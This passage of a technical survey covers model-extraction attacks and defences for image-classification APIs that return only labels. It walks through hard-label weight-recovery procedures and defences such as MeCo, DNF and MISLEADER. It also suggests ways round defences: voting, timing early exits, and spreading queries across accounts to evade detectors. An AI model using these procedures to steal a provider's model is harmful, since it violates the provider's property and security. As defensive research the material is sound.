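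To see how loose the bound is, let the loss be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Then ρ is 1/2, and the bound becomes S × W₁. Suppose changing each of the 3,072 values in a picture by 8/255 can turn a nearly certain "cat" into a nearly certain "dog". This change has a length of about 1.74 and shifts the probabilities by 2 in total, so S is at least 1.15. Once W₁ exceeds 0.87, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. A distance of 0.87 corresponds to a difference of only about four brightness levels out of 255 at a typical pixel. No published generator comes close to matching real photographs that well without being trained on any.

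The bound has a more basic problem when the API returns only labels. It assumes that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, but a label jumps from "cat" to "dog" at the decision boundary. No finite S allows such a jump, so the bound can apply to the victim's hidden probabilities but not to the labels the attacker receives.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that their defence works partly by pushing the generated images further from the real ones, which raises the upper bound on the gap. But a higher bound doesn't mean a larger gap, and DisGUIDE's clone classified real images well even though the images DisGUIDE generated look nothing like photographs.

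### What is missing for deep networks

The counting bound depends on the number of meaningfully different classifiers, and the noise formula depends on q, the number of correct labels needed without noise. Nobody knows either number for a deep image classifier. Active-learning proofs usually track which models remain possible after each answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this analysis as very complicated for deep networks and leave it to future work. The proofs also assume that the attacker knows what type of model the victim is, which the ten-class image API does not reveal.

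General lower bounds exist, but they give such a wide range that they are of little practical use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote two that depend on the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible way. If the victim's error rate is ν and the clone's is ν + ε, the number of labels needed in the worst case is at least on the order of:

- (ν + ε)D/ε² for an attacker who learns from randomly drawn inputs
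- ν²D/ε² for an attacker who chooses which inputs to have labelled

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors and apply to two-class problems. As a rough illustration, we can use the error rates from DFMS-HL, 4.4% for the victim and 15.5% for the clone, and substitute the 21 million weights of a ResNet-34 for D. The first formula then gives about 265 million labels and the second about 3.3 million, compared with the 8 million that DFMS-HL used. The true D may be quite different from the number of weights, and both bounds hold only for the hardest possible distribution of inputs. Ordinary photographs are probably easier.

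In another worst-case result, cited by Jagielski and colleagues, Das and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the number of layers. This applies to any method that learns only from noisy averages over its data, including the gradient descent that every attack on CIFAR-10 uses to train its clone. If each layer only doubled the number, 34 layers would require about 17 billion samples. Yet attackers have copied trained ResNet-34s fairly well with a few million labels, so trained networks are evidently much easier to learn than random ones, though there is no theory yet of how much easier.

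Attackers who try to recover the weights themselves face a similar obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports that some neurons switch on or off only after exponentially many queries.

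## How many queries does it take to recover the weights themselves?

Researchers have recovered the weights of very small networks almost exactly, with about 160,000 to 107 million label-only queries. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters, they have tested the parts of an attack separately but have not reported how many queries the full attack would take. A rough estimate is hundreds of billions. In each of these attacks, the attacker sends inputs that trace the victim's decision boundary and calculates the weights from the boundary's shape, without needing photographs or a generator.

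Most of this work comes from cryptographers, who treat the weights as a secret key and the API as a cipher the attacker can run on any input. The earlier attacks of this kind needed the network's raw scores, and their inventors regarded hiding the scores as a defence.

### How a bend reveals a unit

The attacks target networks built from ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

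output = max(0, w·x + b)

The unit is on when the total is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network's scores are linear functions of the input, so the decision boundary between "cat" and "dog", where the two scores are equal, is flat. When a unit switches, its contribution to the scores starts or stops, and the boundary usually bends. An attacker who sees only labels can't detect a switch away from the boundary, but can follow the boundary and look for bends.

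Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three units:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

b = max(0, x₂)

c = max(0, −x₂)

It returns "cat" if 2 − a − b − c is positive and "dog" otherwise. The boundary then has four straight pieces:

| Units that are on | Equation of the boundary | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| b | x₂ = 2 | From the far left to (3, 2) |
| a and b | x₁ = 3 | From (3, 2) to (3, 0) |
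| a and c | x₁ − 2x₂ = 3 | From (3, 0) to (−1, −2) |
| c | x₂ = −2 | From (−1, −2) to the far left |

The line through the bends at (3, 2) and (−1, −2) is x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0, which is where unit a switches. Its coefficients give the attacker unit a's weights, 1 and −1, and its bias, −1, up to a common factor. The bend at (3, 0) comes from units b and c, which both switch where x₂ is zero.

The attacker still has to work out which side of the line turns unit a on. With only two inputs, it is also unclear which bends come from the same unit, because a line runs through any two points. More inputs make this easier. With three inputs, each bend is a line and each unit switches along a plane. Two unrelated lines in space rarely lie in the same plane, so if two bends do, they almost certainly come from the same unit.

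### What labels cannot determine

Some changes to the weights never affect a label, so no number of queries can detect them. Examples include reordering the units in a layer and rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights by positive factors that cancel out. When the API hides the scores, the attacker also can't detect a change that multiplies all the final scores by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. "Exact" recovery therefore means finding a network that behaves identically, even if its weights differ.

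Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a negative number turns the unit on where it used to be off, so the attacker must find the correct sign for every unit.

### Trying every combination

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover weights from labels alone. Their attack applies to networks with two labels and a single score, which is positive for one label and zero or negative for the other. It uses points on the boundary but doesn't look for bends:

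1. **Find boundary points.** The attacker starts from a random input and moves in a random direction until the label changes. A binary search then locates the change to within a distance ε, such as 10⁻¹⁴.

2. **Measure the slope at each point.** The attacker changes the first input value by s₁, which leaves the boundary, and then changes value i by the amount sᵢ that returns to it. The score is zero at both boundary points, so s₁w₁ + sᵢwᵢ = 0. This gives the ratio of w₁ to wᵢ, where w₁ and wᵢ are the combined weights of the whole network near that point.

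3. **Guess which units were on.** To recover n units, the attacker needs n + 1 boundary points, each with a particular combination of units on. The labels don't reveal the combinations, so the attacker tries every choice of n + 1 points and solves equations for the weights, layer by layer.

4. **Discard the wrong networks.** Most guesses produce a network that contradicts the measured slopes or the victim's labels on random inputs.

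Chen and colleagues tested untrained networks with random weights and networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows some results for the untrained networks, each at the finer of the two precisions tested.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4, in two layers | 75 | 193,000 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,029 | 789,000 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 8,201 | 12 million |
| 50,240 | 2 | 100,485 | 83 million |
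| 25,120 | 4 | 100,489 | 107 million |

Every weight in these five copies had an error below 0.000005. Extra precision takes relatively few additional queries. For the network with 2,048 inputs, reducing ε from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ raised the number of queries by about 14% and made the largest weight error about 160 times smaller.

The parameter counts make the networks sound larger than they are. Almost all the parameters connect a long input to two or four units, and the attack becomes impractical as the number of units grows. With d inputs and n units, the number of queries is roughly proportional to:

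d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε)

Each additional unit doubles the number of queries. With 3,072 inputs, 20 units and ε = 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives about 150 billion queries. The computing time grows even faster, in proportion to n × 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. For a single layer of ten units, this expression is about 10³⁴.

Later researchers say the attack needs a polynomial number of queries, meaning the number grows like a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' formula, in which the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of units.

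### Following the boundary

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, avoid the guessing by using bends. Their attack, presented at the EUROCRYPT 2025 cryptography conference, works with any number of classes and recovers one layer at a time:

1. **Find a boundary point.** The attacker draws two random inputs with different labels and runs a binary search between them.

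2. **Walk to a bend.** The attacker finds a second boundary point nearby and continues in a straight line through both. The line stays on the boundary until the boundary bends away from it.

3. **Measure the boundary on both sides of the bend.** Small steps followed by binary searches show which way each flat piece faces. The bend is where the two pieces meet. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,070 dimensions, one fewer than the surface along which the unit switches.

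4. **Group the bends by unit.** Two bends from the same first-layer unit fit into one flat surface of 3,071 dimensions. Two bends from different units almost always span all 3,072. Once two bends match, the direction at right angles to their shared surface gives the unit's weights, up to a positive or negative factor.

5. **Find the sign.** The attacker walks along the boundary away from the bend, once on each side, and measures how far it is to the next bend caused by a unit in a later layer. The side with the shorter distance is probably the one where the unit is on. The attacker repeats this at many bends and takes a majority vote.

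6. **Move to the next layer.** The attacker can now calculate the output of the recovered layer for any input. Surfaces that look bent from the input are flat when measured in terms of this output, so the same procedure works again.

The sign test works because units in later layers tend to reach their switching points sooner on the side where the target unit is on. Suppose the attacker moves in the direction that changes the target unit fastest, by an amount δ, while each of the other d − 1 units in the layer changes by about δ/√d. The combined change in the layer is then about √2 × δ if the target unit is on, but only about δ if it is off, because an off unit outputs zero. Units in later layers should therefore change about 1.4 times as fast on the "on" side. Carlini and colleagues measured an average ratio of about 1.2. If only 55% of the comparisons point to the correct side, the attacker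 needs about 1,000 of them for 99% confidence.

Deeper layers also need more bends. At any given bend, a third-layer unit receives zero from every second-layer unit that is off, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weights on those connections. The attacker has to collect bends until each incoming unit has been on at least once. Early layers took a few thousand bends, but later ones could take millions.

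### What the million-parameter test showed

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 units each, a fourth hidden layer of 64 units, and ten outputs. They recovered most weights to at least 18 bits of precision, or about one part in 260,000, and found the correct sign for all 832 hidden units, though 13 needed a second run. Recovering the weights up to their signs took about 16 hours on a 256-core computer, and finding the signs took another 8.5 hours.

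These times leave out several parts of a real attack. The researchers did not include the time for grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks by simply comparing every pair among a million. They calculated the slopes of the boundary directly from the network's formulas instead of measuring them with queries. They also assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, so the test doesn't show how errors would build up from one layer to the next. They leave a complete black-box attack to future work.

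Carlini and colleagues report no query total, but their procedure allows a rough estimate. Measuring which way one flat piece faces takes 3,071 binary searches. At 50 queries per search, measuring both sides of a bend takes about 300,000 queries, so a million bends would take about 300 billion. That is about 75 times the roughly 4 billion queries used by ZSDB3KD, the clone-training attack that needs the most. Recovering only the first layer, which contains 84% of the parameters, would take around a billion queries, assuming a few thousand bends. A better-designed attack might need fewer queries by measuring fewer directions at each bend.

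### Units that almost never switch

The claim that the attack is polynomial assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit without an enormous search. Ito, Miura and Todo argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (CRYPTO 2026) that this assumption fails as networks get deeper. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, sent them random Gaussian inputs, and recorded how often each unit was on.

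For the units in each layer that were closest to always on or always off, the chance of seeing one in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends found for a unit was roughly proportional to how often it switched, so a unit that switches a thousand times less often takes about a thousand times as long to find.

An attacker can safely leave out a unit that is always off, because it doesn't affect the labels. But leaving out a unit that is always on makes the weights recovered for the next layer wrong. Ito and colleagues tested this by leaving out one such unit in the ninth layer while recovering the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but then the error levelled off.

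Their solution, cross-layer extraction, finds the missing weights by looking at the next layer. An always-on unit p never cuts its output off at zero, so it simply computes w_p·z + b_p, where z is the output of the layer before it. A unit in the next layer then switches where:

Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + v_p(w_p·z) + constant = 0

Here hⱼ are the outputs of the other units in p's layer, and v are the next unit's weights. The attacker can measure this surface from the next unit's bends and read off v_p × w_p, which gives the missing weights up to a factor. If a layer has several always-on units, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. These mixtures are enough to build a copy with the same outputs, as long as the units stay on.

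In tests on MNIST networks with 64, 128 and 256 units per layer, the method correctly found that the fourth layer contained 1, 2 and 13 always-on units, respectively. The recovered mixtures matched the true weights almost perfectly.

Both sides could be right about the networks they tested. Carlini and colleagues used four hidden layers, where rare units caused difficulty but didn't stop the attack, while Ito and colleagues used 20 layers. The exponential growth is an experimental finding, not a proof, and it depends on how the inputs are chosen. Choosing them differently might make the rare units switch more often.

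The choice of inputs also limits what cross-layer extraction guarantees. If each of 1,000 units is in its rarer state on at most one input in a billion, the copy is wrong on at most one input in a million, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the attacker's. A unit that stays in one state for Gaussian noise may change state for photographs, and the copy could then give a different label from the original model.

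### Faster grouping and other kinds of network

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, speed up the grouping step that Carlini and colleagues left out of their running time. The original method compares bends in pairs with a slow matrix calculation, so the work grows with the square of the number of bends. The new method calculates an approximate weight vector for each bend and compares these vectors by simple multiplication and addition. In high dimensions, vectors from different units are nearly at right angles, so they are easy to tell apart. The average work grows in proportion to the number of bends, and Chen, Tang and colleagues report that recovery was several orders of magnitude faster.

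This reduces computing time but not necessarily the number of queries, because the attacker must still find and measure the bends. The test networks were small: one had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units, or about 17,000 parameters, and the other was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so the attacker can combine bends from all those positions.

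*Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to networks that classify linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. Each item's label depends partly on its neighbours, so the attacker queries two connected items together. The largest victim network had 10,660 parameters. With 48.68 million queries, about 4,600 per parameter, the copy gave the same label as the victim for all 8,171 items tested.

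### Exact weights or a trained clone?

An attacker who recovers the exact weights has a copy that matches the victim on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. The attacker can then calculate as easily as the owner which changes to an image will fool the victim. Exact recovery also avoids a limit on trained clones, whose accuracy on photographs depends on how useful the generated images are.

But an exact copy has the same accuracy as its victim. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked classifies just 52% of test images correctly, because it lacks the convolutional layers that make modern image classifiers accurate. DFMS-HL used 8 million queries to clone a much better victim, and its clone is far more accurate than that network. The clone would be more useful to someone who wants a working classifier, even though it makes many mistakes that its victim doesn't.

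The attacks on weights also make demands that the ten-class image API would not meet:

- **Precision.** The binary searches need inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such as 10⁻¹⁴. The brightness levels of an ordinary image file are far too coarse for this.
- **Control of the inputs.** The attacker must be able to send any numbers at all. Carlini and colleagues ran their sign test on values between −5 and 5, although they had trained the network on pixels between 0 and 1.
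- **Architecture.** The attacker must know the number of layers and the number of units in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address victims whose design is unknown.
- **Accurate arithmetic.** Small errors in one layer carry over into the next. Ito and colleagues call both their own attack and the one by Carlini and colleagues "entirely theoretical" for this reason, since they assume that the attacker can locate bends without error.

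A ResNet-34, the usual victim in clone-training experiments, has more than 20 times as many weights as the largest network in these tests. It also has 34 layers, with shortcuts that carry values past some of them. The fully connected networks in these attacks have no such shortcuts.

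## Which defences still work when only the label is returned?

Defences that change the label on unusual images still work to some extent. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a defence called MISLEADER lowered a clone's accuracy from 84.67% to 71.04% after 8 million label-only queries. Defences that alter the probabilities but normally leave the top label unchanged lowered the clone's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

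These figures are for an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who repeats queries or uses real photographs might recover much of the lost accuracy.

### Altered probabilities

Prediction poisoning, a defence by Orekondy and colleagues, returns false probabilities meant to send a clone's training in the wrong direction. The provider keeps a stand-in for the attacker's clone and calculates how different answers would change the stand-in's weights. The provider then returns probabilities that push the weights away from where the true ones would, within a limit on how far the returned probabilities may differ from the true ones. A later method, gradient redirection, also uses a stand-in. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, object that the provider would have to know the attacker's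 queries in advance to train the stand-in for gradient redirection.

Prediction poisoning changes the probabilities an API returns, to mislead an attacker who trains on them. Suppose the victim model gives a picture 0.60 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", and the defence changes these to 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. An attacker who trains on the changed numbers learns that this cat looks much like a truck. But the top label is still "cat", so an API that returns only the label gives the same answer with or without the defence. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) calls prediction poisoning "inapplicable" to systems that return only hard labels.

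Wang and colleagues tested both methods with a limit of 1 on the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. This lets the provider move 0.5 from "cat" to "dog", which is enough to change almost any label. But the methods seem to have changed few labels, since the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 0.3 points and the label-only clone's by 0.4 to 0.6.

Defences that alter probabilities struggle even when the API returns probabilities. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) write that existing defences of this kind cannot effectively withstand the latest attacks designed to get around them.

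### False labels for unusual images

To hinder a label-only attacker, the provider has to return some wrong labels, preferably only to the attacker. A data-free attacker's images usually look unlike the victim's training data, so several defences try to give worse answers to out-of-distribution inputs.

Adaptive misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, alters the answers only for inputs that look out of distribution. Researchers disagree about whether it belongs among the defences for label-only APIs. Sanyal and colleagues describe it as more sophisticated than prediction poisoning, while Schwarzer and colleagues group the two together as methods that need probabilities. It affects the label only if it alters the prediction enough to change the top class. If "cat" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the label stays "cat" when "dog" rises to 0.40 but becomes "dog" when "dog" rises to 0.50.

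An ensemble of diverse models (EDM) uses several classifiers that give the same labels to ordinary photographs but different labels to unusual inputs. They all label a photograph of a cat "cat", but one may label a generated image "cat", another "frog" and a third "truck". Because different classifiers handle different queries, the attacker's labels don't come from a single consistent classifier.

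Both defences need examples of unusual images for their design or training, but Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can't know what a data-free attacker will send. Sanyal and colleagues add that attackers can defeat such defences by adapting their queries. They cite a theoretical argument by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which first appeared in 2018, before either defence existed, and so could not have tested them.

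### Random changes to the input

MeCo, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, avoids sorting queries into honest and suspicious ones. A small extra network h adds a perturbation to every image before the victim classifies it:

answer = V(x + h(x, ε))

Here ε is random noise that the provider redraws for each query, so the same image can receive different labels. The perturbation also depends on the image. A small perturbation is enough to change the label of an image near a decision boundary, and Wang and colleagues expect most of the attacker's images to lie near one.

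The provider trains the victim and the extra network together, using its own training images. In each step it first alters the images to make them harder to classify, as a rehearsal for difficult customer photographs. It then minimises two terms:

loss = CE(V(x̃ + h(x̃, ε)), y) + γ × ‖V(x + h(x, ε)) − V(x)‖₁

The first term keeps the label correct on the altered image x̃. The second keeps the probabilities for the original image x close to what they would be without the perturbation, and γ sets the weight of the second term.

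Neither term rewards the network for changing the answers to unusual images. An extra network that added nothing would reduce the second term to zero. MeCo therefore seems to rely on the side effect that training restrains the perturbation only on images like the provider's own. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' report that the defence becomes less effective as the attacker's images get closer to the training data.

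MeCo works much better against DFME, which estimates gradients from probabilities, than against DFMS-HL, the label-only attack by Sanyal and colleagues. It lowered the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 clone from 87.36% to 51.68%, and that of DFMS-HL's clone from 84.67% to 76.86%. If the loss changes by 0.0003 over one of DFME's tiny steps and MeCo's random perturbations add an error of about 0.05, DFME would have to average about 28,000 repeats to reduce the error to the size of the change. DFMS-HL calculates its gradients on the clone, where the provider can't disturb them, so MeCo harms it only through wrong labels.

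*Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang et al., 2024) changes the model's weights instead of the input. During training, the provider looks for weight changes that have a large effect on the model's outputs for simulated unusual images but little effect on those for the provider's own images. Wang et al. report lower clone accuracy with both soft and hard labels.

### Answers from the early layers

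The early layers of an image classifier mostly detect simple features such as edges and textures. Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, use this in a defence called DNF. They attach a small classifier, called an exit, to each of several layers in the victim model. A query leaves the network at the first exit that is confident enough, and the API returns that exit's label.

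The defence is meant to let customers' photographs reach the last exit while attack images leave early. Suppose an early exit returns its label only when it is at least 90% confident. For a photograph of a cat, the first exit might assign "cat" only 30%, so the image continues through the network. For a generated image, it might assign "truck" 95%, so the attacker receives "truck" even if later layers would have produced a different label.

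To get this behaviour, the provider trains the exits with opposite goals for the two kinds of image. For its own images, it minimises the following sum over the exits:

L_id = Σᵢ [I(X; Zᵢ) − I(Zᵢ; Y) + αᵢ K(i) H(Vᵢ(x))]

H is the entropy of the exit's prediction. K(i) is 1 for the last exit and −1 for the others, so training makes the last exit confident and the earlier ones uncertain. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first two terms make the features Zᵢ keep what helps predict the label Y and drop other details of the image X. For unusual images, which come from a pretrained generator, the provider reverses these goals.

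DNF adds parameters equal to only 0.47% of the victim's and leaves the original weights fixed. Luan and colleagues report that it roughly doubles efficiency compared with earlier defences, since attack queries use fewer layers. But if those early answers arrive measurably sooner, the attacker could time the API and discard the labels that came back fastest.

### Training against a simulated thief

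MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, makes the imagined attacker part of the defender's training. The provider wants a replacement model D that gives customers the same answers as the original victim V but is hard to copy. How hard it is to copy depends on the best clone an attacker could train from it, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. In outline:

min_D { E_real [ℓ(D(x), V(x))] − λ × E_sim [ℓ(C*(x), D(x))] }

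where C* = argmin_C E_sim [ℓ(C(x), D(x))]

The loss ℓ measures disagreement. On the inner level, a simulated attacker trains the clone C* to imitate D as closely as possible. On the outer level, the provider adjusts D to stay close to V on real inputs while increasing the clone's remaining error, and λ sets the balance between these two goals.

The provider doesn't have the attacker's images, so Cheng and colleagues simulate them with altered versions of the victim's training images. This more closely matches the images of attackers who have similar photographs than of attackers who generate all their images.

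MISLEADER then replaces the single model D with an ensemble of networks, each distilled for the same purpose but with a different architecture. Cheng and colleagues expect this to make cloning harder, because a clone with one architecture has to imitate the combined behaviour of several.

### Results against a label-only attack

Cheng and colleagues compared the defences, along with another called ACT, against DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 clone and 8 million queries.

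| Defence | Clone accuracy | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.67% | – |
| Gradient redirection | 84.28% | 0.39 |
| Prediction poisoning | 84.06% | 0.61 |
| MeCo | 76.86% | 7.81 |
| DNF | 76.51% | 8.16 |
| ACT | 73.93% | 10.74 |
| MISLEADER | 71.04% | 13.63 |

When only the label is returned, MISLEADER lowers the clone's accuracy from about 85% to 71%. Against DFME, an attack that uses probabilities, the fall was more than three times as large, from 87.36% to 40.70%. On CIFAR-100, DNF and ACT did slightly better than MISLEADER with the same clone architecture.

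The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. Luan and colleagues claim reductions of up to 12% beyond earlier defences, but here DNF improves on MeCo by only 0.35 points. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the standard deviation for MeCo was 2.09 points, so this difference is no reason to prefer DNF.

Cheng and colleagues also appear to have copied some rows from earlier results by Wang and colleagues. The figures for the undefended victim and for MeCo match to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, which would almost never happen in separate runs. MISLEADER's own score therefore comes from a different set of experiments, and reruns of the same attack by different teams have often differed by more than 13 points.

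It is also unclear whether the attack was data-free, because Wang and colleagues don't specify in their main text whether they ran DFMS-HL with drawn shapes or real photographs. Their results on the undefended model give a clue.

| Victim's dataset | Undefended clone, Wang and colleagues | Drawn shapes, Sanyal and colleagues | Photographs, Sanyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.67% | 84.51% | 83.37% to 92.26%, depending on the collection |
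| CIFAR-100 | 72.57% | 43.56% | 72.83%, from CIFAR-10 |

On CIFAR-100, the attacker almost certainly had real photographs, since drawings gave a result 29 points lower, so these results probably describe an attacker with borrowed images. The CIFAR-10 results could describe an attacker with or without them, because they fit drawings but also fit house numbers, which gave 84.83%.

All the CIFAR-10 tests of DFMS-HL stopped at 8 million queries, so they show how much accuracy the attacker lost at that budget but not how many more queries would recover it. If a defence only slows the clone's learning, 20 million queries might be enough to reach 84%. If it makes the labels consistently wrong on the attacker's images, no number of similar images would be enough. Wang and colleagues report that MeCo beat the other defences across a range of budgets, but that doesn't show how much accuracy an attacker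 would gain from a larger budget.

An attacker who only wants to fool the victim with altered images may not need the accuracy the clone loses to the defence. Much less accurate clones have worked well for this against undefended victims, so a clone with 71.04% accuracy could too, unless the defence also interferes with the altered images.

### What honest users lose

A defence that changes labels will sometimes change them for honest customers. Wang and colleagues measured the victim's accuracy on standard test images, using a small LeNet for MNIST and a ResNet-34 for the other two datasets.

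| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.91% | 94.91% | 76.71% |
| Prediction poisoning | 98.87% | 94.58% | 75.42% |
| Gradient redirection | 98.73% | 94.65% | 75.60% |
| MeCo | 98.63% | 94.17% | 75.36% |

On CIFAR-10, MeCo lowers accuracy by 0.74 points for customers and 7.81 points for the attacker's copy. Customers get about 74 more wrong labels in every 10,000, roughly a 15% increase in errors. Keeping their loss this small depends on a step that makes the training images harder. Without it, the victim's accuracy was more than 5% lower.

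Tests on standard images probably understate how much these defences harm honest customers, because those images come from the same source as the training data. A real customer may send cartoons, night-time photographs or pictures from an unusual camera. All of these defences give their worst answers to images unlike the training data, and they cannot distinguish an honest customer who sends such images from an attacker.

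Random answers also mean that a customer who uploads the same picture twice may get two different labels. Some defences cost the provider money. MeCo makes training 1.3 times as expensive. Wang and colleagues criticise EDM for storing several models, and MISLEADER's ensemble has the same drawback. If every model in the ensemble contributes to each answer, the provider also has to run all of them for every query.

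### Repeating the query

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that an attacker can in principle overcome fresh random errors by repeating each query and taking a vote. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) tested voting on victim models that are random by design.

A spiking neural network passes signals as brief pulses, somewhat like nerve cells. The version that Moshruba and Parsa studied processes each picture over ten time steps. At each step, every pixel produces a pulse with a probability equal to its brightness, so a pixel at 30% brightness produces about three pulses in ten steps. Because the pulses vary randomly, the same picture can receive a different label when it is submitted again.

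Varying the label returned for the same image limits how often any clone can agree with the victim. If the victim answers "cat" to a picture 60% of the time, a clone that always answers "cat" agrees with a single answer 60% of the time, and no clone can do better. Moshruba and Parsa average this limit over many images and call it output consistency. They estimated it by querying each image 25 times.

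| Dataset | Consistency on test images | Consistency on random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.959 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.809 | 0.547 |

On MNIST, the spiking network almost always gives customers the same answer to the same digit, while its answers to random pixels vary a great deal. This is close to what a provider would want. On CIFAR-10, the randomness also affects customers, because about one answer in five differs from the most common label for that picture. The spiking network's accuracy there was 72.56%, compared with 80.21% for an ordinary network of similar design.

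Moshruba and Parsa gave their attackers ten real training images per class and 102,400 label-only queries, so these attacks were not data-free. One attack, by Papernot and colleagues, makes new images by altering the ones it has. Moshruba and Parsa ran it on MNIST with one query per image, and again with five queries per image and a vote on the label. Both runs had the same total query budget, so the voting attacker could label only 20,480 different images.

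| Victim and attacker | Agreement on test images | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one query | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking network, one query | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking network, five queries | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

The last two columns show how often images altered using the clone fooled the victim. Voting removed the spiking network's protection against targeted attacks, even though the attacker labelled a fifth as many images and made no more queries in total. The untargeted figure of 63.6% is partly inflated because the test also counts labels that changed by chance.

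Agreement on test images stayed about 6 points lower than for the ordinary network. Labels for real digits are 99.7% consistent, so noise in them can't explain the gap, and Moshruba and Parsa do not identify the cause. The gap did not appear on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, no attack exceeded 38% agreement with either kind of network, so the study provides little evidence about protecting a classifier of photographs.

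*Marich* (2023), an attack that queries victims with public data, offers weaker evidence about noise added during training. It was tested on victims trained with differential privacy, which adds such noise so that no single record has much influence. The copies were about 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than copies of ordinary victims. Adding noise to the answers also hurt the attack, by an amount that depended on the method.

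### Attacks adapted to the other defences

Wang and colleagues tried two attackers who knew about MeCo, and neither used voting. The first ran DFME and added random perturbations to its queries. Its clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 51.68% to 25.79%, so a sensible attacker would not do this. The second ignored the probabilities and trained on labels alone, and its clone reached 41.23%. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 87.36% a clone reached when the victim was undefended and returned probabilities. A fairer baseline is the 68.40% that the Dual Students team got from DFME with labels and no defence, because DFME does badly with labels even when the victim is undefended.

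Voting might work better against MeCo. At five queries per image, a budget of 8 million queries covers 1.6 million images, and Sanyal and colleagues found that DFMS-HL already performed well against an AlexNet after 1.26 million queries. But voting recovers the victim's original label only if that label is still the most common one after the perturbation. If MeCo consistently pushes an image from "cat" to "dog", a vote over five queries will return "dog" more reliably than a single query would.

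Voting won't help the attacker against DNF if the same image always leaves at the same exit, because it will get the same wrong label every time. In that case, the attacker is better off sending more realistic images, since DNF, MeCo and EDM all give their worst answers to unusual ones.

On CIFAR-100, the DFMS-HL clone reached 59.30% accuracy with MeCo in place, probably with the help of real photographs. That is about 16 points more than Sanyal and colleagues achieved with drawn shapes against a similar victim with no defence. If Wang and colleagues' attacker did have photographs, they raised the clone's accuracy by more than the defence lowered it.

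## Can a provider detect the queries or make them too expensive?

A provider can often recognise a data-free attack within about 50 queries if they all come from one account. But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, which weakens most detectors. The FlowGuard detector ignores accounts, but it also blocked 17% of ordinary pictures in its published test. Prices and rate limits seriously hinder only the largest attacks. At $0.25 per 1,000 images, the 8 million queries of the DFMS-HL attack would cost $2,000.

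### Distances between one customer's images

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that examines the distances between the images in one account. The distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected an honest customer's images to behave similarly. An attacker who makes new images by altering old ones, as Papernot and colleagues did, puts many of them at almost the same distance from their originals. The provider tests for this in three steps:

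1. **Measure.** For each new image, the provider finds the nearest earlier image from the same account that received the same label, and records the distance.
2. **Wait.** The test starts once the account has more than 100 recorded distances. The provider then discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. **Test.** The Shapiro–Wilk test scores how closely the remaining distances fit a bell curve, with 1 as a perfect fit. A score below a threshold, such as 0.95, raises an alarm.

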